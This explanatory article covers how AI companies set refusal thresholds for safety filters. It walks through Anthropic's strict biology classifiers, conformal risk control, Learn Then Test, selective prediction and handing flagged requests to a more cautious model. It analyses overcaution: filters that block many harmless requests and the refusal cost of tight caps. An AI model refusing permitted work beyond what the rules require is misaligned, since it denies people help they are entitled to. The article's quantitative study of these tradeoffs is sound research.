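Anthropic reversed its priorities for Fable 5, launching the model with almost all biology queries blocked and accepting many false alarms because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a safety margin, a band of very likely harmless requests that the classifier still blocks.

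Being flagged also became less of a problem for users, because Fable 5 passed flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. This makes a stricter threshold easier to justify, since most people with a harmless question still get an answer.

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. This figure isn't comparable with 0.05% of exchanges, because a session can contain many exchanges and Fable 5's classifiers also covered cyberattacks and attempts to copy the model's abilities. If each exchange had an independent 0.05% chance of triggering a block, a session of 50 exchanges would have about a 2.5% chance of at least one block.

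The loss could be much larger than average for scientists. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI on how the safeguards affected independent tests, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it and reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches to the weaker model. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a switch. Anthropic did not give the starting rate for this drop, just as OpenAI did not for its 65% fall in undesired answers.

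Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Fable 5.1, reported in September that the company had kept the same biological safeguards. On a billing help page, Anthropic listed biology among the categories with its lowest false alarm rates as of that month, but gave no percentage. To disrupt coordinated attacks, it charges for requests in these categories that are blocked before any output. This makes repeated attempts more expensive for attackers, but someone whose harmless question triggers the classifier may also be charged.

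None of these later announcements gives a rate of missed attacks or sets a limit on it. Anthropic prioritized preventing harm in biology but did not state how much harm it was willing to tolerate.

### One model with several operating points

A single refusal threshold for everyone blocks some biologists' legitimate requests in order to stop a few attackers. Anthropic addresses this by giving vetted users looser safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, for instance, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. The company can then choose a different threshold for each group, but it has to check who belongs to each one.

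Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, built the adjustment into the model itself. Their setting, α, is the fraction of answers to each prompt, counting from the worst, whose average score the training aims to raise. At α = 0.2, this is the worst fifth of answers, and at α = 1, it is all of them. They varied α during training and added a small network that adjusts some of the model's weights to match it, so an operator can change the setting later without retraining.

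On a test of harmful answers, where higher scores are safer, the worst fifth of the adjustable model's scores averaged 8.54. This nearly matched the 8.58 of a model trained only for α = 0.2, although the adjustable model had never seen that exact value in training. An untrained model with the desired caution described in its prompt scored 0.98.

However, the adjustable model gained little over a permanently cautious one trained only at α = 0.1, which scored within 0.06 points of it at all four levels that Liu and colleagues held back for testing. The gain was larger when the task was to write positive film reviews. The adjustable model scored 0.90 at α = 0.8 and the cautious one scored 0.79, though scores varied widely between training runs.

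The main experiments used a model with 70 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and other AI models scored the answers. The α here also differs from the one in *CORA*, where α limits the rate of harmful actions. Setting α = 0.01 focuses this model on its worst 1% of answers, but doesn't guarantee that any particular share will be harmless.

Liu and colleagues leave open how an operator should choose α. Because someone could also use it to make a model less careful, they recommend that operators in high-stakes fields such as medicine restrict users to a tested range and log every choice.

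## Certifying a moderation threshold with conformal risk control

A company that sets a limit on harm needs a refusal threshold that will meet the limit on future requests. It can test thresholds on a calibration set, a collection of labelled examples kept apart from training, but a threshold may look safe on a thousand examples just by chance. Conformal risk control and Learn Then Test are statistical methods that leave a margin for chance. Neither requires the filter's scores to be accurate, but if the scores are poor, the company will have to refuse many requests to meet its limit, or it may find no acceptable threshold at all.

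### A limit on the average

Conformal risk control, a method from 2022, starts with a loss, which measures the harm done in one case at a given threshold on a scale from 0 to some maximum B. In the simplest version, the loss is 1 if the assistant answers a harmful request and 0 otherwise, so B is 1. The method requires that the loss never rise as the threshold becomes stricter, which holds here because a stricter threshold can only turn answers into refusals.

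The company chooses a budget α and works out the loss of each of its n calibration cases at every candidate threshold. It then takes the least strict threshold for which

(n × average calibration loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The numerator is the total loss in the calibration set plus the worst possible loss on one further case. With 999 cases, B = 1 and α = 1%, the number of failures plus one, divided by 1,000, must be at most 0.01, so the company can accept up to 9 failures. If a threshold of 0.7 let through 14 harmful requests, 0.6 let through 9 and 0.5 let through 3, the company would choose 0.6.

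The expected loss on the next case is then at most α if the calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely. They are exchangeable if the company draws them all at random from the same traffic.

To see why, suppose the company also knew the label of the next case. It could then find the least strict threshold at which the average loss over all 1,000 cases is at most 1%. This ideal threshold doesn't depend on the order of the cases. Every order is equally likely, so the next case is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, and its expected loss at the ideal threshold is the average loss, which is at most 1%. The company doesn't actually know the next label, so it assumes the worst loss, B. This makes its chosen threshold at least as strict as the ideal one. A stricter threshold never increases the loss, so the expected loss at the chosen threshold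 is also at most 1%.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates this proof into two steps. The first shows that if the loss never rises, the choice of threshold is stable, meaning that leaving out one case can't push the threshold to the unsafe side of the ideal one. The second derives the limit on risk from this stability alone. A loss that sometimes rises can therefore have a similar guarantee if the choice of threshold is stable for some other reason.

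### A limit on the chance of a bad threshold

The guarantee applies to the average harm rate over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn, but the company draws only one. In the example with 9 permitted failures, if the company can adjust the threshold finely, the true harm rate averages 1% across possible calibration sets, but it exceeds 1% for about 46% of them and exceeds about 1.6% for 5% of them.

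This matters for a large assistant because all later queries share the threshold. Over a million requests, a true rate of 1.6% produces about 16,000 harmful answers where the budget allowed for 10,000. As with the shared p in the first section, more traffic doesn't correct the error. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) shows that the observed rate settles at the threshold's true risk, even if that is above α. A regulator who oversees a thousand small services, each with its own calibration set, might accept a limit on the average risk, since risks above and below the limit would largely cancel out. That averaging doesn't protect the users of a single assistant, who all depend on the same calibration set.

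*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) provides a guarantee about the threshold itself. The company chooses a budget α and a small probability δ, often 10%, and the threshold's true risk exceeds α with probability at most δ.

Before looking at the calibration data, the company lists its candidate thresholds, usually from strictest to loosest. It then tests each in turn, supposing that the true risk is over budget and asking how surprising the data would be. If each case either fails or doesn't, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. For k failures in n cases, the chance of seeing so few when the true risk is exactly α is

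p = Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. If p is at most δ, the company certifies the threshold and tests the next one. It stops at the first threshold that doesn't pass, and may use any that did.

With 999 cases and a true harm rate of α = 1%, the chance of 5 or fewer failures is 6.7% and the chance of 6 or fewer is 13%. Since δ = 10%, the company may accept only 5 failures, compared with 9 under conformal risk control. This stronger guarantee brings the average true harm rate down to about 0.6% but causes more refusals.

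Testing many thresholds would normally make it more likely that an over-budget one passes by luck. The fixed order prevents this, because a wrong certificate is possible only if the first over-budget threshold on the list passes its own test, and the chance of that is at most δ. A company that doesn't fix an order has to correct for the number of thresholds. In *IntroConformal*, Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) removed unsupported claims from AI descriptions of images, using 400 calibration images and up to 20,000 candidate thresholds. They had to loosen a 10% target to 17% for the guarantee to cover all the thresholds at once.

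Learn Then Test also works for losses that sometimes rise as the threshold becomes stricter, such as the share of harmful answers among all answers given. If an assistant answers 100 requests and 2 of the answers are harmful, the share is 2%. If a stricter threshold then blocks 10 of the harmless answers, the share rises to 2 in 90, or 2.2%.

The probability δ applies to each calibration separately. A company that recalibrated every week with δ = 10% could expect to be over budget in as many as five weeks a year.

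### How often simple rules exceed the budget

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested how much these precautions matter. System One models answer a yes-or-no question with a score that their makers present as a probability. Messoudi and Mansar compared several of them with other filters on six datasets. Two contained user prompts to moderate, one contained attempts to hijack an AI with planted instructions, and one contained records of AI agents at work. In the other two, the filter discarded irrelevant search results, and the more serious error was discarding a relevant one. They tested 47 model-dataset pairs at six risk budgets from 5% to 50%, for a total of 282 settings.

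They tried three rules for choosing each threshold. The naive rule takes the scores at face value, so for a 10% budget it allows everything that scores below 10%. The empirical rule picks the threshold that blocks the fewest harmless items while keeping the observed risk on the calibration set within budget. The third rule is Learn Then Test with δ = 10%.

| Rule | Settings with a measurable risk | Over budget on test data | Average excess | Largest excess |
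|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 105 (42.0%) | 7.09 points | 73.26 points |
| Empirical | 209 | 108 (51.7%) | 1.17 points | 8.57 points |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 12 (7.8%) | 0.10 points | 3.47 points |

The empirical rule fails about half the time because it chooses a threshold whose risk on the calibration data is just under the limit. The true risk may then be above or below the limit, depending on chance variation in the sample.

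The 7.8% for Learn Then Test excludes the 129 settings in which it certified no threshold. The theory limits wrong certificates to 10% of all settings, and the observed rate on that basis was 4.3% (12 of 282). Comparing this rate with the 10% limit is rough because many of the settings shared a calibration set and the test sets had only 250 to 1,050 items, so a threshold whose true risk was within budget could exceed the budget in the test by chance.

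When no threshold passes, the system has to block everything or, in the search tasks, keep everything. This happened often with strict budgets. Learn Then Test certified a threshold in only 10 of 47 cases at a budget of 5%, and in 36 of 47 at 50%.

Usefulness also falls steeply as the budget shrinks. On WildGuardMix, one of the two sets of user prompts, a small specialized filter called Qwen3Guard allowed 95.1% of harmless prompts with a certified 15% budget, 87.9% with 10% and only 42.7% with 5%. At 5%, the empirical rule allowed 72.9%, but its risk on the test data was 6.2%. The guarantee therefore lowered the share of harmless prompts that got through by 30 percentage points. Better scores reduce this loss. Jev, a System One model, allowed 77.8% with a certified 5% budget.

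Certification can make a filter more permissive. With a 15% budget on the same dataset, the naive rule allowed only 68.7% of harmless prompts with Jev, because Jev's scores overstated the risk there. Learn Then Test allowed 96.8% and stayed within budget. Messoudi and Mansar trained a small open model for 37 minutes on one graphics card, which raised the number of settings with a certificate from 13 to 31 out of 36. So a company that can't certify a threshold may do better to improve its filter than to loosen its budget.

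### From test data to ordinary traffic

The budgets of 5% to 50%, which sound high for harmful content, limit the share of unsafe items among those the filter allows. In the four safety and moderation datasets, between 44% and 67% of all items were unsafe. On WildGuardMix, where 44.4% were unsafe, a filter that allowed everything would have met the 50% budget.

Unsafe requests are far rarer in ordinary traffic than in WildGuardMix. With the certified 15% budget, 12.8% of the WildGuardMix prompts that Jev allowed were unsafe. This and the other published figures imply that Jev allowed about 67 of 377 unsafe prompts, or 18%. If one request in 10,000 were unsafe and Jev had the same error rates on safe and unsafe requests as it did on WildGuardMix, about 18 in every million allowed requests would be unsafe, or 0.0018%. That risk is about 7,000 times lower than on WildGuardMix, with the same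 filter and threshold.

So a company can't take a budget from a benchmark and apply it to its own traffic. If one request in 10,000 is unsafe, a filter that blocks nothing has a risk of 0.01%, far below the strictest budget in the study. The share of unsafe requests that the filter misses is easier to transfer, because it doesn't depend on how common unsafe requests are. It still depends on the kind of unsafe request, since some are much harder to recognize.

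### Several budgets at once

Most companies have more than one limit to meet, and Learn Then Test can cover several together. For each threshold, or combination of thresholds, the company tests every risk separately and uses the largest of the p-values, so a setting passes only if it passes the test for every risk. For example, a company could test whether any threshold both misses at most 5% of attacks and refuses at most 0.1% of ordinary conversations. If none passes, the company needs more labelled cases, a better filter or looser limits.

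*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) arranges several filters in order of priority. Each has a score, a threshold and a response, such as refusing or asking the model to try again. The first filter whose score passes its threshold determines the response. Each budget caps the average loss caused by one filter's interventions, such as the drop in helpfulness when it refuses, and the algorithm makes the filter as strict as possible within that cap. These budgets therefore limit lost usefulness, as Anthropic's caps on refusals do, rather than the harm that gets through.

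A simple version of the algorithm sets the thresholds one after another, each as strict as its budget allows on the calibration data. But a looser first filter passes more cases to the second, so an unlucky first threshold also affects the second filter's losses. Joshi and colleagues show that this simple version can exceed its budgets by any amount. Their full algorithm sets each later threshold as if the earlier filters were slightly looser than they are, which keeps each filter's expected loss within its budget, as in conformal risk control.

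This caution can leave part of a budget unused, especially for filters late in the order. With costs between 0.5 and 1 and 500 calibration cases, the formula allows up to 0.003 to go unused for the first filter and up to 0.035 for the third. The second amount would be 35% of a budget of 0.1.

Joshi and colleagues tested the algorithm on questions from a public safety dataset, using 500 cases for calibration and 500 for testing. The first filter screened for violent crime, weapons and self-harm, the second for other crimes, defamation and breaches of privacy, and the third for answers whose wording the model had low confidence in. Each filter refused when triggered. Averaged over ten random splits of the data, the risks came close to their budgets. The algorithm also did better on its overall objective than three versions of Learn Then Test, which were cautious because they had to correct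 for every combination of thresholds they tested. In this test, the simple version of the algorithm did about as well as the full one, so the full version's extra protection matters mainly for small calibration sets and unusual data.

### How many labelled cases a small budget needs

Even if a company observes no failures, it needs enough cases to show that it meets its budget. With no failures in n cases, conformal risk control with B = 1 requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. For Learn Then Test, the p-value is then (1 − α)ⁿ, which must be at most δ, so n must be at least log δ / log(1 − α).

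| Budget | Clean cases for a limit on the average | Clean cases for a 90% certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 45 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 2,302 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | about 2.3 million |

A single failure would raise the last row to about 2 million and 3.9 million.

When losses take values between 0 and 1, a more efficient statistical test can certify more systems. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compares three tests on 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. At strict targets, the simplest test certified 51 combinations and the most efficient one certified 80. Many of the rest could not be certified because the model's error rate was above the target, so it would have had to decline a minimum share of requests, as the next section explains. But no test that counts only failures can improve on the last column of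 the table. A system whose true failure rate is exactly α shows no failures in n cases with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, and a valid test needs n large enough to keep that probability below δ.

A large company can collect messages much faster than it can label them. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, ChatGPT received 2.3 million about every 80 seconds. At 30 seconds per message, one person would need almost ten working years to label that many. A company with billions in revenue could afford this once, but it would have to repeat the labeling after every change to the model or filter that might affect the harm rate.

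Labelling only unsafe requests would take as much reading as before if the company had to find them by random sampling. If one request in 10,000 is unsafe, a limit of one harmful answer per million requests allows the filter to miss 1% of the unsafe ones. A 90% certificate for 1% takes only 230 unsafe requests, but the company would have to read about 2.3 million randomly sampled messages to find them. In practice it would probably use requests that testers wrote or that an existing detector had flagged. The certificate would then cover only those kinds of request, and the kinds that the detector misses would remain untested. A later section describes other ways to estimate such low rates.

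### Wrong labels

A small budget also requires very accurate labels. False alarms can outnumber real cases of a rare harm, as in the earlier example of a psychosis detector. If a grader wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, no threshold can be certified for a budget of one in a million. People can correct this error fairly easily by rechecking the answers marked as harmful.

Harmful answers that the grader marked as harmless are much harder to find, since any answer marked harmless could be one of them. If graders overlook a tenth of harmful answers at random, a certified rate of 1% may really be 1.1%. The error can be far larger if the grader is an AI model that misses the same disguised requests as the filter, because it would then mark nearly all the harmful answers that the filter let through as harmless.

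Atabuzzaman and colleagues had a person check 372 labels that an AI model had given to claims about images, and the person agreed with 86% of them. Labels of that quality could hardly support a risk budget of 1%, let alone one in a million.

### Groups within the average

A system can meet a limit on average risk while small groups face much higher rates, as in the figures on ChatGPT users in distress. If a group accounts for a share q of the traffic, its harm rate can reach α/q while the overall rate stays within α. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) proves this for tool calls, the structured commands that AI agents send to other software. It proposes a separate risk budget and threshold for each kind of field in a command, each calibrated on its own data.

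The same approach would work for separate groups of users or topics, but it would need many more labelled cases. At a budget of one in 1,000, a single 90% certificate covering everybody takes 2,302 clean cases. If a company has ten groups and wants all ten certificates to hold at once with 90% probability, it can set δ to 1% for each group. It then needs 4,603 clean cases per group, or about 46,000 in total.

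Cases from very rare groups are hard to find. OpenAI estimates that one ChatGPT message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample would need about 23 million messages to include 2,302 of them. A detector could find them faster, but it would miss the people whose symptoms are hardest to recognize, who may also be the people the assistant serves worst. A company can't guarantee a rate for every group, so it has to choose a few. The strongest candidates are groups that face severe harm and are large enough to measure.

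### When the traffic changes

All these guarantees assume that future requests resemble the calibration set. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* shows that if they don't, the expected risk of a fixed threshold is at most α plus the total variation distance between the old and new traffic. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* derives a similar limit. A distance of one percentage point raises the limit from 10% to only 11% for a budget of 10%, but to about one in 100 for a budget of one in a million. If a new jailbreak that the filter never catches made up 0.1% of requests, the harm rate would rise to about one in 1,000, a thousand times the smaller budget.

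The most reliable remedy is to recalibrate on labelled cases from the new traffic, which removes the added term and gives a new certificate. This requires another set of labels, and the old threshold stays in use until they are ready. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* extends the limit on average loss to data that are not exchangeable, provided the loss never increases as the threshold becomes stricter. A company could also adjust the threshold slightly after every labelled result. In Kotte's tests, this cut the rate of violations from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually.

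Sudden changes are harder to handle. Kotte also calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, in 16 combinations where the model's error rate was above the target. A fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of them, and continual adjustment also missed it in 14 at each of the seven speeds Kotte tried.

A company can also use an anytime-valid test, which it can check after every result without weakening the guarantee. One version works like a series of bets that the risk is below the budget α. The stake starts at 1, grows after each harmless result and shrinks after each harmful one. If the true risk is at or above α, the stake has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. With δ = 10%, the company can therefore certify the system once the stake reaches 10.

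*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) compared an anytime-valid method with the older ones on medical exam questions and school mathematics problems, some arranged so that the data changed during the test. Learn Then Test exceeded a 20% risk budget in all ten runs on the shifted medical questions. On one shifted series of mathematics problems, conformal risk control had a risk of 14.6% against a 5% budget. The anytime-valid method stayed within budget in every run of all 16 tests.

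Kotte's anytime-valid monitor certified none of the 16 transfers between datasets, which was the right result, since the older methods had failed on most of them. On data where the target was achievable, it still let the model answer 65% to 97% of the time. But the monitor needs the correct label for every case, which an answer key provides for exam questions. A moderation filter usually gets no reliable label unless a person reads the conversation. A company could have people label a random sample of each day's traffic, though a smaller sample would make the monitor react more slowly. Without a certificate, the assistant would have to decline the affected requests or hand them to a person or a more reliable model.

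## Declining or handing over requests: selective prediction

In selective prediction, a system answers a request only when it is confident enough, and otherwise declines it or hands it to a person or another model. Its coverage is the share of requests it answers. Its selective risk is the average loss on those requests. If each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and each right answer as 0, selective risk is the share of answers that are wrong. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every confidence threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The curve shows a version of the harm-utility tradeoff in which coverage measures usefulness.

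Selective risk means little on its own, because a model that answered only the easiest question could score 100% on the questions it answered. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) criticizes studies that report only accuracy on answered questions, and instead compares methods at equal coverage.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured such a curve for a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. The network was right about 93.54% of them when it answered every time. Geifman and El-Yaniv set a cap on selective risk, used about 5,000 labelled images to find a threshold that would meet the cap with 99.9% probability, and tested it on about 5,000 others. The last three columns of this table follow from their test results:

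| Cap on selective risk | Selective risk in the test | Images declined per 1,000 | Wrong answers per 1,000 images | Extra images declined per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5.72% | 22 | 56.0 | – |
| 5% | 4.86% | 40 | 46.6 | 2.0 |
| 4% | 3.80% | 68 | 35.4 | 2.5 |
| 3% | 2.61% | 103 | 23.4 | 2.9 |
| 2% | 1.49% | 153 | 12.6 | 4.6 |
| 1% | 0.92% | 214 | 7.2 | 11.3 |

Tightening the cap from 6% to 5% meant declining two more images for each error avoided. Tightening it from 2% to 1% meant declining 11 more for each error avoided, because the network had already declined the images with the lowest confidence and was classifying most of the rest correctly.

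### A price or a cap

One way to pick a point on the curve is to assign a cost to errors and refusals. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for this case. Let r be the chance that an answer is wrong, L the cost of a wrong answer and d the cost of declining. Answering costs rL on average, so the system should decline when rL > d, or r > d/L. If a wrong answer costs $100 and a refusal costs $5, the system should decline whenever the chance of error is above 5%.

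Geifman and El-Yaniv capped the selective risk and looked for the highest coverage within that cap. They preferred this because it is often hard to say how bad an error is compared with an abstention. In their example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver, a designer without a cap would have to weigh crashes against interruptions.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that under both approaches the system should answer requests whose expected loss is below a threshold and decline those above it. The same kind of rule applies when a company fixes a minimum coverage and then minimizes risk. Anthropic did something similar when it capped refusals and looked for the classifier that stopped the most attacks.

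A cap therefore implies a judgment about how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal. In the table, moving from a 2% cap to a 1% cap meant declining about 61 more images per 1,000 to avoid 5.4 errors. A company that chose the 1% cap would be acting as if a wrong answer were at least 11 times as bad as a refusal. If it thought an error was only three times as bad, a cap of about 3% would suit it better. A company that can't state this ratio directly can work it out from its cap and consider whether it is willing to defend it.

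The threshold for a single request can be higher than the cap. Under the 1% cap, the network still answered some images with a much higher chance of error than 1%, because the many easy images kept the average low. It would have been wrong on about 9% of the images it declined in the last step. Franc and colleagues show that the best threshold is never lower than the cap.

The harm of a refusal divided by the harm of an error should determine when to decline a single request, as in Chow's rule. Kotte suggests using this ratio as the cap on the error rate. If an error is as harmful as 11 refusals, the cap is about 9%. The network was wrong on only 6.46% of images, so it would answer everything, and its errors would do as much harm as about 710 refusals per 1,000 images. With a cap of 1% or 2%, errors and refusals together would do only as much harm as about 290 refusals.

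### When a price and a cap come apart

A penalty and a cap that lead to the same threshold today may lead to different ones when the mix of requests changes. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* shows that the best threshold under a cap generally depends on that mix, even if the chance of answering each request correctly stays the same.

For example, an assistant might give a harmful answer to 0.1% of easy requests and 5% of hard ones. If 10% of requests are hard, it can answer everything with a selective risk of 0.59%, which is within a cap of 1%. If the hard share rises to 30%, the risk of answering everything rises to 1.57%, and the assistant has to decline almost half of the hard requests to stay within the cap. Since the hard requests all carry the same risk, it would have to choose among them at random, which the rule from Franc and colleagues allows. Someone with a hard question might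 then get no answer because of what other people asked that day.

If the assistant gives a harmful answer a fixed weight, measured in refusals, other people's requests don't affect whether it answers a given request. With a weight of ten refusals, it always answers the hard requests, and with a weight of 30, it always declines them. But a fixed weight doesn't limit the harm rate. With a weight of ten, the assistant would let the rate rise to 1.57% without changing its behavior.

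A company could also meet a cap on selective risk by attracting more easy requests, without making the hard ones any safer. A separate cap for the hard requests would prevent this.

Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule doesn't give the best tradeoff when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The calibration methods in the previous section, which enforce a cap, don't need accurate scores, which is a strong practical reason to use a cap for an assistant whose confidence is often misleading.

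As with the phone agents in *CORA*, the error rate depends on the denominator. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* describes a system that solves mathematics problems within a limit on the length of its reasoning. On a difficult test set, the system aimed to give wrong answers to at most 6.5% of all problems, and it gave wrong answers to 5.8%. But it gave right answers to only about 16.6%, so roughly a quarter of its answers were wrong. Users need this per-answer rate to judge how far to trust an answer.

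Penalizing wrong answers during training can also backfire. If a model earns one point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for no answer, it scores better by not answering when its chance of being right is below half. A weak model may then stop attempting hard problems before it has learned to solve them. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* rewards only right answers during training and sets the threshold for answering afterwards. On one set of problems, its system got 33.9% right and 7.1% wrong, while a model trained with the penalty got 29.4% right and 10.2% wrong.

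### How much a system must decline

Some caps on selective risk can be met only by declining many requests. Kotte uses the average loss if the system answered everything (μ), the cap (α) and the largest possible loss on one request (M) to derive the minimum share of requests the system must decline.

Let p be the coverage. The requests that the system answers contribute at most αp to the average loss μ, because their selective risk must be no more than α. The requests it declines would have contributed at most M(1 − p), because none of them could have caused a loss greater than M. Therefore

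μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p)

and rearranging this gives

share declined = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α)

To reduce its error rate from 5% to 1% when the largest loss is M = 1, a system must decline at least 0.04/0.99, or 4.04%, of requests. Out of 1,000 requests, 50 would have received wrong answers. If the system declines about 40 of those and nothing else, about 10 wrong answers remain among the 960 requests it answers, which is 1%. If the largest loss were 0.5, each refusal could prevent at most half as much harm, and the system would have to decline at least 8.2% of requests.

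A real system declines more requests than the minimum because it can't predict exactly which of its answers will be wrong. The image network declined 21.4% of images to meet a 1% cap on its error rate, when the minimum was about 5.5%.

A better model lowers the minimum share of inputs it has to decline. On a task of finding names in news articles, a model with 3 billion parameters had an average loss of 42%, so with a 10% cap it would have to decline at least 35.6% of inputs. A model with 72 billion parameters had an average loss of 24%, which lowered the minimum to 15.6%.

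For rare harms, the minimum share of requests that must be declined is tiny. Reducing a harm rate from one in 10,000 to one in a million requires declining at least 99 requests per million. But if the filter also declines 100 harmless requests for each harmful one, it declines about 10,000 per million, or 1%, and nearly all the lost usefulness comes from its mistakes.

Kotte also tested three informal rules that chose a confidence threshold from calibration data without any guarantee. The tests covered five models on eight datasets, with a cap of 10%. The rules exceeded the cap in 7.5% to 12.5% of these settings, even though they declined 85% to 87% of requests on average. Models that always answered exceeded it in 90% of settings. Conformal risk control, covered in the previous section, never exceeded it and declined only 7.5% of requests, but those figures include only the settings where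 it could certify a threshold. Those settings were mostly easier, so the comparison isn't fair to the informal rules.

### Handing over to a more cautious model

A request that one model should not answer alone may still get an answer from another. Anthropic used this approach when it passed flagged requests from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, propose a way to do it within a set budget. Their system has a Primary model, which is cheaper or more helpful, and a Guardian, which is more accurate or more cautious and may be a human expert. It works in three steps:

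1. The Primary scores every possible answer.
2. The system makes a shortlist of all answers whose scores are within λ of the highest.
3. If the shortlist has only one answer, the system gives it. Otherwise, the Guardian chooses from the shortlist.

A larger λ makes the shortlists longer and sends more requests to the Guardian. For each calibration case, the loss is the difference between the Guardian's score for the best possible answer and its score for the best answer on the shortlist. The system uses conformal risk control to find the smallest λ that keeps the expected loss within the budget α.

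Overman and Bayati first tested this on 684 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The Primary was GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, and the Guardian was the full GPT-4.1. The budget limited the loss of accuracy compared with sending every question to GPT-4.1. These are averages over 30 random splits of the questions:

| Setting | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Sent to GPT-4.1 |
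|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano alone | 55.9% | $0.03 | 0% |
| Budget of 25 points | 62.1% | $0.19 | 27.7% |
| Budget of 10 points | 76.6% | $0.41 | 62.1% |
| Budget of 5 points | 80.6% | $0.52 | 78.9% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 83.3% | $0.62 | 100% |

The system stayed within each budget on average. It was 3.1 points more accurate than choosing a model at random for the same total cost when the budget was 10 points, but 1.1 points less accurate when the budget was 25. The budget doesn't cover the Guardian's own mistakes. The Guardian, GPT-4.1, was wrong on about 17% of the questions, so a budget of 5 points allows an error rate of about 22%.

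The second test dealt more directly with harmful answers. It used pairs of answers for which human annotators had picked the more helpful one and rated how severely each violated safety standards, from 0 to 3. Overman and Bayati kept only pairs in which helpfulness and safety conflicted. GPT-4.1 acted as the Primary and scored helpfulness while ignoring safety.

On its own, the Primary chose the more helpful answer for 51.9% of prompts, and its choices were on average 0.676 points more severe than the safer answer. With a budget of α = 0.30, the excess severity fell to 0.245 and the share of more helpful choices to 32.5%, and 72% of prompts went to the Guardian. With α = 0.10, the figures were 0.080, 21.4% and 92%. The trade-off became steeper as the budget tightened, as it did for the image network. Each 0.1-point reduction in severity lowered the share of more helpful choices by about 4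 percentage points between the Primary alone and a budget of 0.60, and by almost 7 between budgets of 0.30 and 0.10.

These results are probably optimistic, because the Guardian in this test was a rule that used the severity labels and so always identified the safer answer. A real model or person would make mistakes. In both tests the system chose among a few fixed answers, whereas an assistant writes its own. Overman and Bayati note that free text would need a different measure of loss.

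### Prices and caps for a whole deployment

A company can also use prices for some harms and caps for others. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose this for a whole deployment, including its models, data sources, filters and human reviewers. RADE stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency. Its first formula gives the expected cost per request:

C = computing + retries + human review + Σ pₖLₖ

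Here pₖ is the probability that a request leads to harm of type k, and Lₖ is the damage done by that harm. The sum includes only harms with a defensible price, such as wasted staff time. The company then looks for the system with the highest net value,

RADE = U − λC

where U is the average usefulness of the requests that the system completes correctly, and λ converts costs into the same units as usefulness.

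Harms that can't reasonably be given a price, such as severe clinical errors or leaks of sensitive personal data, each have a cap, pₖ ≤ εₖ, instead of a term in this sum. A system that exceeds any cap is unacceptable, however useful it is. Further limits apply to response time, computing capacity and the private data that leaves the company's control. Some safety laws, covered in a later section, also combine a cap with costs.

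Abbas and colleagues use two hypothetical systems to explain why they subtract cost from usefulness rather than divide usefulness by cost. The first completes 20% of requests correctly at a cost of $0.01 per request. The second completes 90% at $0.10. Each correct completion is worth $1, and failures do no damage. Dividing gives 20 for the first system and 9 for the second, which ranks the first higher even though it completes far fewer requests. Subtracting gives a net value per request of 0.20 − 0.01 = $0.19 for the first and 0.90 − 0.10 = $0.80 for the second, which ranks the second higher, as most companies would want.

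Which system is better depends on the price of harm. Suppose we change the example so that the first system declines the requests it can't complete, while the second gives wrong answers to its remaining 10%. If each wrong answer does more than $6.10 of damage, the first system has the higher net value. If wrong answers are a severe harm with a cap of 5%, the company can't use the second system.

The proposal gives no method for choosing the caps, such as whether a severe clinical error should happen at most once in 10,000 requests or once in a million. Abbas and colleagues call the caps value judgments and warn that the company has an interest in setting them loosely. They want regulators, independent outsiders or the people who bear the risk to help set the caps, and the company at least to publish them with reasons. They also want each cap to hold within every affected group.

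Every cap on a severe harm involves a tradeoff with refusals, even when that harm is kept out of the sum. If lowering a cap from two severe errors per million requests to one would mean declining 10,000 more harmless requests, a company that keeps the higher cap has decided that preventing one such error isn't worth 10,000 refusals. Publishing that figure with the cap would give outsiders something specific to dispute.

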